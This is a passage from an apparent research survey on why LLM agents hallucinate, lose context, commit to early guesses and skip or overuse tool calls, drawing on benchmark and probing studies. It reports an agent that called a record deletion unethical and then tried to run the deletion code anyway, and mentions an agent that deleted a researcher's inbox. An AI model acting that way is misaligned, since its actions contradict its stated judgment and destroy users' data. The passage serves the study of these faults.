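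The scores are a poor measure of the effect of length alone, because more data also means more work. An agent with 200 products to check has more chances to make a mistake than one with 20. Claude's window held only 200,000 tokens, so the harness also cut off the earliest text at the longest setting. At 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.2's score rose from 38.7% to 49.3% when the model wrote code to handle the data and saw only the result. That change shortens the context, but it also passes much of the work to a program. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn new material from their context, has a similar problem. Most models solved 25% to 35% of its tasks with up to 4,000 tokens of context and 5% to 10% with more than 32,000, but longer material is also harder to learn.

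Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text. Mittal gave models the same operations, up to 32, in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history, or all in one prompt. With the shortened history, success fell faster as steps were added, whereas it should have fallen more slowly if length caused the decline. Putting all the operations in one prompt made little difference to the rate of decline. Mittal concludes that agents fail because each step depends on earlier ones. However, the shortened history may have left out information the agent needed, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect of length. The models were also mostly small or old, and the tasks were artificial.

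Shortening the history had the opposite effect in web searches. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models with context windows of 200,000 tokens or more. On one benchmark, GLM-4.7 answered 33.8% of questions correctly with its full history and 49.0% with compaction. It also made more than twice as many tool calls with compaction. A search history contains many failed attempts, which an agent can do without, whereas Mittal's agents depended on the results of earlier steps.

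These searches also complicate the link between length and overconfidence. Confident wrong answers were more common in short runs. As the history grew, agents increasingly stopped too early, long before their context windows were full, either giving up or giving wrong answers that they admitted they had not verified. Telling them to keep searching barely helped. For GLM-4.7, the share of runs that ended this way fell from 58.2% to 57.8%.

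### Whether better scoring can help a system without access to truth

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) draw the most sweeping conclusion from how models compute. Kalai and colleagues attribute the persistence of hallucination to scoring. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that a transformer represents only relations between tokens. It places "Socrates" near "Athens" because the words occur together, and it has no separate record of what is true. Where training text is sparse, it generates something that fits the pattern. In their view, rewards may change how often this happens, but they can't give the model a way to detect that its output is false.

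On this account, a model can only produce a continuation, so guessing is never a choice. The authors propose a "Licensing Oracle", a program outside the model that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the system to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented every false answer in their tests, and they take this as proof that the cause is in the architecture.

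The oracle's success doesn't support that inference. A checker that already has the right answers would stop a false claim whatever its cause, including a habit of guessing learned from rewards. The argument about continuations also has a gap, because "I don't know" is itself a continuation. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to write it and that better benchmarks may reduce some hallucinations, but they deny that the model has any internal means of determining when to abstain.

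Experiments contradict that denial, at least in its general form. In the Google DeepMind experiment, changing the confidence signals inside models changed how often they abstained. The Claude models in Chroma's tests tended to abstain when the text left them unsure. Xia and colleagues found that an agent's stated doubt was a good sign that its answer was wrong. They ran each search several times and, before choosing an answer, discarded the runs that ended with the agent expressing doubt or giving up. This raised average accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 percentage points. A confidence signal can be useful without amounting to knowledge of the world if it is weaker when the model is wrong.

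The rebuttal is stronger where that condition fails. Hu and colleagues tested several error detectors on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the scientist questions. Semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.53, hardly better than chance. Detectors that used the model's internal activity reached 0.57 to 0.66, and a checker with access to both scientists' profiles reached 0.99. When a familiar association produces a confident error, an outside source helps far more than the model's own uncertainty. An agent still has to consult that source and let it override the association.

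### What the impossibility proofs imply for everyday errors

Mohsin and colleagues go further and argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. In their basic proof, they list all possible models and all possible inputs, and pair the first model with the first input, the second with the second, and so on. They then define the correct answer to each input as something other than what its paired model says, so every model is wrong at least once.

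The proof defines the truth based on the list of models, so it doesn't show that any model is wrong about a real question, such as the columns of a customer table. It also counts "I don't know" as an error, because the truth it defines is always some other answer.

They extend the result from one error to infinitely many. The printed proof fails because it relies on the remainder when k is divided by k + 1, which is always k. It therefore still guarantees only one error for each model. The proof is easy to repair by cycling through the models so that each comes up infinitely often. But infinitely many errors can still be rare, since a model that fails on one input in a billion fails infinitely often if there are infinitely many inputs.

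Another proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can answer it correctly in every case. A model that must answer yes or no will therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. This limits agents that check code, but the proof doesn't apply to an agent that can say it can't tell.

The result closest to everyday work is about facts that follow no pattern, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theorem. The number of training examples a model needs to learn such facts grows at least in proportion to the number of facts, but an agent with a database can look them up instead.

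Mohsin and colleagues trace hallucination, poor use of long contexts and weak reasoning all to the limits of computation, training data and model capacity. This is a kind of common-cause claim, but it is too general to explain much about particular agents. The limits of computation apply equally to every model in the scientist test, yet the models' error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% on the same questions. Those limits also applied when the profiles were in the prompt, yet six of the eight configurations then made no mistakes.

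## The view that these are separate faults that set one another off

A fourth view is that the failures have separate causes but occur together because one sets off the next. For example, an agent guesses a column name and builds on it as if it were fact. By the time it sends an email, it has hallucinated, skipped a lookup and ignored an instruction. Models also go wrong in different places, which a limit that applies equally to every model can't explain. One model loses count of captured chess pieces but predicts the effect of a move fairly well, while another does the reverse. To support the view that the failures are separate but linked, researchers have to show that they can occur apart and that one leads to another.

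### Errors that come apart under controlled conditions

*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested models in worlds where software tracks every relevant fact, which makes it possible to change one condition at a time. The questions concern chess positions, the log of an agent working in a Linux terminal, or rooms on a grid with objects, doors, fires and floods. An answer counts as a hallucination when it contradicts the state of the world.

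Perception questions ask about something the model can see now, and memory questions about something it has to track over time. Causal questions mostly ask what an action would lead to. Uncertainty questions test whether the model says "can't determine" when the evidence is missing. GPT-5.5, with reasoning switched on, had these error rates:

| Setting | Perception | Memory | Causal | Uncertainty |
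|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid rooms | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| Chess | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | not tested |
| Terminal | 0.9% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 23.1% |

The same model almost never overclaimed in the grid rooms but did so on nearly a quarter of the uncertainty questions in the terminal. It made causal errors more often in the grid rooms than in the terminal.

Models also differ in which kinds of question they get wrong most often. In chess, with both models using reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 got 48% of the causal questions and 2% of the memory questions wrong, while GPT-5.4-mini got 13% of the causal questions and 75% of the memory questions wrong. If general ability explained all the errors, the stronger model should have done better on both.

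Small changes to a model's input can also raise its error rate. GPT-4o-mini made errors on 18.8% of questions when the grid rooms were given as a list of objects, and on 39.5% when they were drawn in text characters. In chess, adding a one-line description of the board with two pieces swapped raised GPT-5.5's error rate from 0.3% to 4.0%, although the input still included the correct board. Accurate text can also raise the error rate. On one grid level, Opus 4.6 made errors on 28.4% of questions without a notice board stating the rules and on 42.0% with one.

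More reasoning sometimes reduces one kind of error but increases another. In the grid rooms, it cut Opus 4.6's perception errors from 3.7% to 1.7% but raised its causal errors from 20.1% to 25.2%. In the terminal results, however, extra reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 with every type of question.

Liu and colleagues infer that different hallucinations come from distinct failure modes. Their inference is convincing for errors of skill, such as miscounting or mispredicting a flood. But most of the questions require a definite answer, so a model that miscounts has no chance to admit doubt. The views about scoring and about uncertainty are about what a model does when it lacks the answer, and only the uncertainty questions test this directly.

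Even on those questions, GLM-5's error rate was 0% in the grid rooms but 33.7% in the terminal, so a model's readiness to abstain isn't a fixed trait. But the terminal questions come with logs of tens of thousands of characters, and the researchers kept only the questions rated difficult. A model may therefore fail to abstain because it hasn't noticed that the evidence is missing, rather than because it prefers to guess.

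### Wrong however asked, or wrong only as asked

Wrong answers to plain factual questions also differ in kind. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by repeating the question with different wording, instructions or sampling settings. If the model gets the answer right at least once, the paper calls the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from people answering "two" to "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" even though they know it was Noah's ark. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. If it is never right but expresses doubt at least once, the paper counts the error as expressed uncertainty, not as a hallucination.

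Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered factual questions without tools. About ten rewordings per question were enough for stable labels. Of the questions the models first got wrong, 62% were labelled semantic illusions, 36% confabulations and 2% expressed uncertainty. With one added instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions rose only slightly, to 64%.

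The two kinds of hallucination respond to different repairs. Without the invitation to express doubt, seven methods based on uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. These methods saw only the original question, so the difference doesn't simply follow from how the researchers assigned the labels.

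This is good evidence that "hallucination" covers more than one fault, but the effect of the invitation also partly supports a shared cause. Most of the confabulations came from models that would admit doubt when a prompt allowed it. These models lacked the knowledge, which is one fault, and answered anyway, which is another. The scoring view attributes the second fault to training, and that fault could also make an agent overconfident and hasty.

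The share of semantic illusions probably overstates what the models know. One right answer is enough for the label, and the models answered only 13% to 17% of the rewordings of a typical semantic illusion correctly. Some of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. Both models are also small, and neither was working as an agent.

### Whether a long list of causes shows independence

Surveys of agent failures tend to produce long lists. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) names eighteen causes and groups them by the stage where the agent goes wrong (reasoning, execution, perception, memory or communication with other agents). The causes include vague goals, poor tool documentation, faulty sensors, badly ranked memories and messages that arrive out of sync.

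Some of these faults clearly have separate origins. A distorted camera lens, for example, has to be fixed separately from a model's failure to admit doubt or ask questions. The list is also useful to engineers because each entry suggests its own repair.

But a list of triggers doesn't show that the faults they lead to are independent. Vague goals, missing documentation and stale memories all leave the agent without something it needs, and each time it could stop, check or ask. If it always presses on for the same reason, the faults that follow the eighteen triggers share a cause. The survey's definition suggests that this cause is overconfidence, because it describes agent hallucinations as driven by overconfident behaviour. Several entries also describe overconfident agents, such as ones that call outdated tools or assume that an impossible plan will work.

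Lin and colleagues compiled their list from published work and did not test experimentally whether removing one cause affects the others. The number of entries also depends on how finely the causes are divided. A survey could count "poor tool documentation" as one cause or three while describing the same problems.

### How an early guess becomes a premise

The best-known evidence that one failure leads to another comes from conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, or shards. One instruction is a school mathematics problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages. Another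 language model plays the user and reveals at most one shard per turn.

The tasks included mathematics, programming, database queries, tool calls and summaries. Fifteen models attempted them, with ten runs per instruction and format, in more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original score, so splitting the instructions lost little information.

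The models could often still do the tasks, but much less reliably. Scores near the top of each model's range fell by 16%, while the gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Two of the models showed the same pattern even when the instruction was split into only two pieces.

Laban and colleagues grouped programming and mathematics conversations by how far each had progressed when the model first proposed a full solution. Models did worst in the conversations where they proposed one early.

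| First full answer, as a share of the conversation | Average score |
|---|---|
| First 20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

The other four tasks are missing because the models usually attempted an answer to them in the first turn.

The snowball problem shows how an early answer can lead to a later error. Suppose the model has been told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but not that any melt. It answers three hours, on the assumption that nothing else matters. Then the user mentions that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. The model could start again and find that Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs five hours. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it calculates that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and adds the 1.2 hours it takes to replace them. The new answer of 4.2 hours is wrong because it treats the three-hour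 guess as a premise and ignores the melting during the extra time.

The conversations show signs of this patching. Successive answers to programming, database and summary tasks grew longer, as if the models were adding to earlier attempts without removing what no longer applied. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27% longer than correct programs written from the complete instruction.

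Models also neglected what users told them in the middle of a conversation. In the summary task, the user provided new documents at each turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations were to documents from that turn, compared with 8% to documents from the second or third. Documents from the first turn were also cited more often than those from the middle turns. Premature answers, unsupported assumptions and context loss therefore occurred in the same set of conversations, although the study didn't measure the models' confidence.

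The timing figures alone can't show that early answers cause low scores, because the models chose when to answer and may have answered early on the problems they understood least. Another test gives better evidence that the earlier conversation does harm. On four tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces of information in a single message, but 59.1 when they arrived over the course of a conversation. When the user also restated everything at the end of the conversation, the score rose to 76.6. The restatement removes the need to remember anything, so the remaining 14-point gap suggests that something earlier in the conversation was still misleading the model.

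### Whether removing the model's own words helps

Newer models still have the problem, though perhaps less severely. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models, scoring each from 0 to 1. Splitting the instruction lowered the score by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5 and 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o.

They then tested how much a model's own replies contribute to the drop in score from splitting. They replayed the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write only its final answer again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovered roughly a seventh of the average drop of about 0.186. In a smaller set of conversations, a placeholder as long as the original reply worked as well as the short one, which suggests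 that the content of the replies mattered more than their length.

This modest average combines large effects in both directions. Removing the replies raised scores for tool calls by 0.223 but lowered them for programming by 0.133, presumably because an earlier draft of a program is often useful. Removing them helped four of the models but lowered DeepSeek V3.2's score by 0.149. An agent's earlier output evidently contains useful work as well as mistakes, so deleting all of it is a poor general remedy.

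Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong. In 48.4% of the 157 failures on tasks with right-or-wrong scoring, at least one replacement led to a correct final answer. That figure probably overstates the effect of single replies, because each conversation had several chances to succeed and some might have succeeded on a second attempt with nothing changed. Reruns of 60 of the strongest effects gave consistent results in only 43 cases.

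*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly found that performance on mathematics problems partly recovered when models no longer saw their past replies. The paper describes cases in which an invented detail passed from turn to turn until it produced a wrong answer, and others in which faulty reasoning led the model to declare a solvable problem impossible. Condensing the history doesn't seem to be enough. *MT-OSC* (2026) reports that this saved tokens but made no statistically significant difference to performance.

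### Preventing the guess and repairing it afterwards

Experimenters can also prevent early answers by withholding the question. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,035 medical cases a piece at a time. In one version, the multiple-choice question came only at the end. In the other, models saw the question first and were told to wait until they had enough information, but more than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns. Laboratory results were especially likely to trigger an answer.

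Four of the models that nearly always gave an answer had these accuracies on the largest set of cases:

| Model | Whole case at once | Question first: first answer | Question first: final answer | Question last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.5% | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.0% | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
| Med42-v2-70B | 86.3% | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Med42-v2-8B | 72.5% | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% |

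All four models did much worse on their first answer than with the whole case. GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-20B then corrected themselves almost completely as more evidence arrived. The two Med42 models, which are trained for medicine, recovered only partly, and they did better when they couldn't answer early. Answering early therefore seems to have made the Med42 models' later answers worse, but not those of the other two.

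These results weaken the claim that a model which takes a wrong turn doesn't recover. However, revising a choice between listed diagnoses is easier than fixing a program, and the models could change their answers without penalty. An agent that acts on its first answer may not be able to do so. If the publisher's agent detects on its fourth step that the column is wrong, it can still correct the list, but the correction comes too late if it sent the mail on its second step.

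An early misreading can be hard to find later. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, give the example of a user who wants a flight "not before 6 p.m.", which the assistant records as "before 6 p.m." Every flight it then proposes is wrong, however well it handles the other requests. When the user rejects one, the assistant can't tell from the rejection which request it recorded wrongly. Starting again would also discard the requests it recorded correctly.

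Their system, Loci, estimates the chance that each recorded request is wrong. It assigns higher probability to flights that fit most of the record, then adds up the probabilities of the flights that each request rules out. If flights leaving at or after 6 p.m. have a combined probability of 70%, Loci estimates a 70% chance that the request "before 6 p.m." is wrong. It deletes requests that are very likely wrong, asks the user about doubtful ones and keeps the rest.

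Across four domains, this reduced the extra turns needed to recover by 46% to 79% compared with the best alternative. The result supports the view that one fault sets off another, since repairing an early error shortened the disruption that followed. However, the tasks had a fixed set of possible answers, and the user's confirmations were always reliable. The publisher's agent would first have to notice that something had gone wrong, and a recipient can reject an email only after it arrives.

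### What repeated runs reveal about commitment

If early commitment is an important link in the chain, a way to detect it before the agent finishes would be useful. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for one in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while processing text. They ran an agent based on Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that it could research with a search tool. At the fourth step, they compared the hidden states from every pair of runs:

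similarity = average over all pairs of cos(state in run i, state in run j)

The cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. If all ten runs have similar states, the agent appears to have settled on one way of handling the question.

When a question's states were more similar, its runs varied less in length. The correlation between similarity and variation in length was −0.35 for Llama and −0.65 for a second model, Qwen-2.5-72B. A monitor that used three partial runs could tell the more variable questions from the more stable ones with an AUROC of 0.81. It could help a developer decide which tasks need more runs or a human reviewer.

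Similarity can't identify the agents that are about to make a mistake. It averaged 0.903 on questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 on questions to which it usually gave the same wrong answer, a difference that could be due to chance. The correlation also disappeared on hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

Much of the similarity in hidden states arises because runs that retrieve the same documents process much the same text. Overlap in the retrieved text predicted uniform behaviour better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. The hidden states added almost no predictive power beyond that overlap.

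Mehta and Datta also told the agent at its third step to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than with neutral filler of the same length, but the difference from the ordinary agent wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% for the ordinary agent. The experiment therefore gives little sign that commitment by itself causes errors, though most of the questions were easy enough for the agent to get right every time. The experiment also didn't test for premature closure by tracking whether the agent ignored evidence against its first idea during a run.

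### Context loss that starts in the harness

Some chains of faults may begin outside the model. When compaction drops a rule from the context, as it did before the agent deleted the researcher's inbox, even a perfectly calibrated model with no bias toward finishing the task could go wrong. This is the clearest case of a separate cause, and the harness needs to be fixed to address it.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, extend the argument to agents that haven't lost any text. They gave seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four tasks with at most ten turns each. One task was to calculate the average profit from a file. In an example they print, the agent gets the right answer within a few turns, then repeats the calculation until it runs out of turns. They call this an operational hallucination because the agent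 behaves as though it hadn't finished.

Another task was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". An agent refused, calling the request unethical and illegal, but then read the database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record.

The researchers blame the loop's design. The model reasons in a single stream of text, which is separate from the actual state of the work (which files have changed, which steps are complete), and ordinary harnesses do little to keep the two in agreement. They propose software that tracks the state, compares each action with the agent's stated intention and ends runs that have stopped making progress. When applied to the recorded failures, these checks caught the violations without blocking harmless runs.

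A harness that stops an agent after three identical calls would have ended the profit calculation whatever had caused the repetition, so the success of such a rule doesn't show that the fault is in the harness. In this study the harness kept earlier tool results from turn to turn, so the correct average was still in the context when the agent repeated the calculation. The repetition is therefore a form of context loss. A better test would add a line such as "Average calculated, task complete" to the context and change nothing else. If the agent then stopped, it had lacked an explicit record of progress. If it kept calculating, the fault would lie in the model.

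### How a chain can start from a common cause

A chain of faults explains how an error spreads, but not why the first error happened. In the split conversations, the trouble usually begins when the model answers too soon. Fifteen models from eight families tended to do this, so the tendency probably has a shared cause. An obvious candidate is training that rewards complete, immediate answers. Such training could produce the early guess, which then leads to patched answers and neglected messages, and it could separately make the agent sound certain when it reports the result.

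Whether the failures share a cause or set one another off, preventing the first guess in a long conversation should reduce the later failures. The two explanations differ on failures that no earlier guess could have caused, so developers could test them by rewarding a model for asking well-placed questions, as in the retraining test for a common cause, and then giving it single factual questions outside any conversation. If the model also becomes less overconfident on those, the retraining has changed something the failures share. If it improves only in long conversations, where its own guesses can mislead it, the better explanation is that one failure sets off the next.

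## Whether agents hold the information they fail to act on

When the publisher's agent emailed the wrong customers, it may have had no sign that `lapsed_on` was a guess, or it may have had a sign of doubt that didn't change what it did. More information would help in the first case. In the second it would do little, and the fix has to make the agent act on the information it already has.

The views make different predictions about whether agents hold the information they fail to act on. If training rewards answering, agents should often have good grounds for stopping and carry on anyway. If learned patterns override evidence, the deciding fact should be in the context but have little effect. The uncertainty view allows that agents may lack a signal of their uncertainty or have one and not use it. If the failures have separate causes, the answer should vary from one failure to the next.

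Researchers can test what information a model holds by asking it a separate question or by training a probe on its internal activity. Both methods can overstate what the model holds, because it may work out the answer only when asked, and a probe may detect information that the model never uses.

### Questions that no lookup can settle

An agent can resolve some uncertainty by looking things up, but not all of it. If it doesn't know which column records payments, it can open the table description. No tool call can settle whether a particular customer will renew next month, because nobody can know that yet. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

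In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) tested twelve frontier models on unknowable questions. Each model acted as an analyst's assistant whose client asked whether an asset's price would be higher ten trading days later. The price had risen in half of the 40 cases, and all the dates fell after the models' training data ended. The model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because no tool or analysis could reliably resolve the question. Aggarwal told the models in the prompt that the search could not return future events. He counts any probability as a commitment.

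| Information shown with the question | Commitment |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Two prices | 14.8% |
| Full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| Full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The panel contained standard measures of trend, volatility and trading volume. These barely help predict whether a price will rise or fall over the next ten days, but including them made the models forecast far more often.

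Aggarwal then varied the panel on another set of 24 events. Commitment was 37.6% with a genuine panel and 36.8% with a wholly fabricated one, in which everything except the asset's name came from a different date. It was 24.5% in the baseline, which Aggarwal describes as having no panel, although it showed the price and two indicators. The models had no way to detect the fabrication, so they weren't ignoring a warning. The result shows that a panel only has to look right to encourage a forecast. In a test of seven models, commitment also rose with the number of indicators, from 0% with none to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

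The 54.0% depends heavily on the definition of commitment. A reply that the price has a 52% chance of rising counts as a commitment, though it is a sensible forecast for something close to a coin flip. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% counted, the figure would be 7.5%. The average stated probability was 7.7 points away from 50% with the full panel, compared with 4.7 points for the bare question. The models therefore seldom sounded sure, but they failed to tell the client that nobody could answer.

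The average also combines very different results from different models. In the fabrication test, most of the effect came from three Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5 committed in 4.2% of cases in the baseline condition, 62.5% with the genuine panel and 70.8% when only the indicators were false. Two OpenAI models and Gemma committed at least 88% of the time in every condition. Four models never committed, though most of the replies from one of them were unreadable. A model's rate also varied between question sets. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5% of the genuine panels here, but on 86.1% of the questions in another set about cryptocurrencies, sports and weather. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 45.8% to 0%.

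### Recognising an unknowable question when asked

A model might commit because it can't read the panel, or because it answers everything. To check this, Aggarwal attached answerable questions to panels from the second set, such as whether a certain indicator was above 42.6. The models declined none of the 864 questions and got one of their 859 answers wrong. These controls also help identify a model that declines everything, which would score perfectly on the unknowable questions alone.

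The models could also recognise the unknowable questions. When Aggarwal told them to classify each question before acting, they labelled the outcome irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time with the full panel. After giving that label, they committed in only 4 of 910 cases (0.4%) across the bare-question and full-panel conditions. The instruction to classify cut commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%.

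The models may have made this judgement only because the instruction prompted it, and once a model has written that nobody can know the answer, declining is the natural continuation. A test of six open-weight models gives more direct evidence that models commit against their own assessment. When asked how much predictive edge they had, the models reported almost none in 89% of the cases where they committed.

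In both tests, the models had enough information to decline. But no lookup could have answered the questions about the future, so the study is about unwarranted commitment rather than skipped lookups.

### Training a small model to decline

Aggarwal also trained a three-billion-parameter model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unknowable cases included an impressive but useless panel. Each of these had a counterpart with a panel that settled the question, so the model couldn't succeed by declining whenever it saw a panel.

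On the original 40 market cases, the trained model never committed, whatever information it saw, and it answered all the answerable questions. But it didn't always decline properly. With two prices, 27 of its 40 responses were searches that could not have helped. The study compares it with the twelve frontier models but not with the same small model before training, so the results don't show how much training changed it.

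The model could have learned to decline any question about the future, because the unknowable market questions were all about the future and the answerable ones about the present. Aggarwal wrote new questions to break this link. One was whether an alarm set for 25 minutes from now would ring before the hour, which the model can calculate. Another was whether a die that someone had already rolled and covered showed at least 6. The model declined none of the 48 answerable questions about the future and all 54 questions about the present that it could not answer. Most of those 54 concerned hidden facts that someone could uncover, so the model had learned to decline when it lacked the answer, even if someone else could find it.

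The training worked much less reliably when the prompt asked for only a decision and a probability. The model then wrote no reasoning, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from at least 88.9% to between 46.3% and 77.8% across training runs. Models from most runs still rarely committed on unknowable questions, but some made useless searches instead of refusing. In one run of a variant trained on 516 cases, the model committed on all 48 questions about cryptocurrencies and weather, with probabilities 18.5 points away from 50% on average. This prompt also offered a search tool, which the comparison prompt did not, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only cause.

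### When a stated penalty changes nothing

The open rubric that Kalai and colleagues propose depends on models becoming more cautious when the question states a higher penalty for errors. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a reward of one point for a right answer and penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong one. A model facing a penalty of 10 should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The models kept answering almost every question, and their stated confidence barely changed. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

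The researchers then had a program decide whether to answer by applying the optimal rule to each model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard exam questions, with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the scores of all ten models in their results. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning went from −0.610 to −0.033, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. When the models made the decision themselves, they were too willing to answer and didn't use the information in their own stated confidence. But all ten scores were still below zero, the score for declining every question, so the models' stated confidence was also too high.

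This differs from the Google DeepMind experiment, in which changing a model's confidence signals changed how often it abstained. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* attributes those results to an internal confidence signal combined with a threshold for answering. Both findings can be true if models have such a threshold but don't raise it when the prompt describes higher stakes. The confidence models state may also differ from the confidence that drives their decisions, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

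### Lookups that models skip and lookups they don't need

Whether an agent needs a lookup depends partly on the model, since one model may know what another has to look up. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four small open-weight models answer each question ten times without tools. If a model failed at least once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model and question. They then offered a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. These are the resulting call rates, worked out from the paper's counts:

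| Model | Arithmetic, tool needed | Arithmetic, not needed | Facts, tool needed | Facts, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 32% | 18% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 40% | 34% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 43% | 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 26% | 17% |

On factual questions, all four models skipped more than half of the searches they needed. They also made many unnecessary calls. On arithmetic, the smallest model called the calculator more often when it didn't need it than when it did.

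Probes could often predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool, though less accurately for factual questions than for arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues conclude that most of the mistakes arise between recognising the need and acting on it. But a probe can learn that long sums are hard even if the model has not assessed its own ability, and the researchers note that the difficulty of arithmetic is visible in the expression itself.

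They also used the probe to force or block tool calls on new questions. For Qwen3-8B, this cut the share of wrong decisions from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on facts. Never calling the tool would also reduce wrong decisions, to about 14% on arithmetic and 26% on facts, so the probe improves less on that rule than on the model's own decisions. The probe has a larger advantage over that rule for Llama-3.1-8B on arithmetic, where it left 14.8% of decisions wrong, compared with about 41% for never calling.

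Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, found similar signals in six models, with AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.96, but the main fault was calling tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks that models can mostly solve without tools. Asking models to use tools sparingly also suppressed calls they needed. When the researchers instead used a probe to choose the response's opening sentence, such as one stating that the model could solve the task directly, calls fell by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%. So the models held a usable signal, but they didn't share a general tendency to skip lookups.

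Some models failed at the final step, making the tool call. When Sun and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before acting, its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it described the calls it would make but didn't produce valid ones.

A similar gap appears in a medical task. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a probe inside Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1% of the hazards. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the share of hazards flagged also depends on how readily the model flags any case.

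### Separating poor information from poor choices

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much an agent loses from uncertainty about its situation and how much from choosing badly given the information it has. Their agent, based on gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal on a nine-by-nine grid. Each prompt showed the whole grid.

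The researchers used probes to estimate where the model represented itself as being, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together these estimates form the decoded belief, a probability for each possible situation. They also inferred from the agent's moves how much it valued each situation. Regret is the value it loses, on average over the decoded belief, by not making the best move for each situation. It has two parts:

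belief–action gap = value of the best single move − value of the chosen move

value of information = value of choosing after learning the situation − value of the best single move

In the paper's constructed example, the agent moves right, which is worth 2.47 on average. Moving up would be worth 3.95, so the agent could have gained 1.48 without learning anything new. This difference is the belief–action gap. Learning the exact situation before choosing would be worth 5.34, so the value of information is a further 1.39.

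Over 3,194 decisions, the researchers compared the move the model made when forced to answer at once with the move it made after reasoning:

| Average | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

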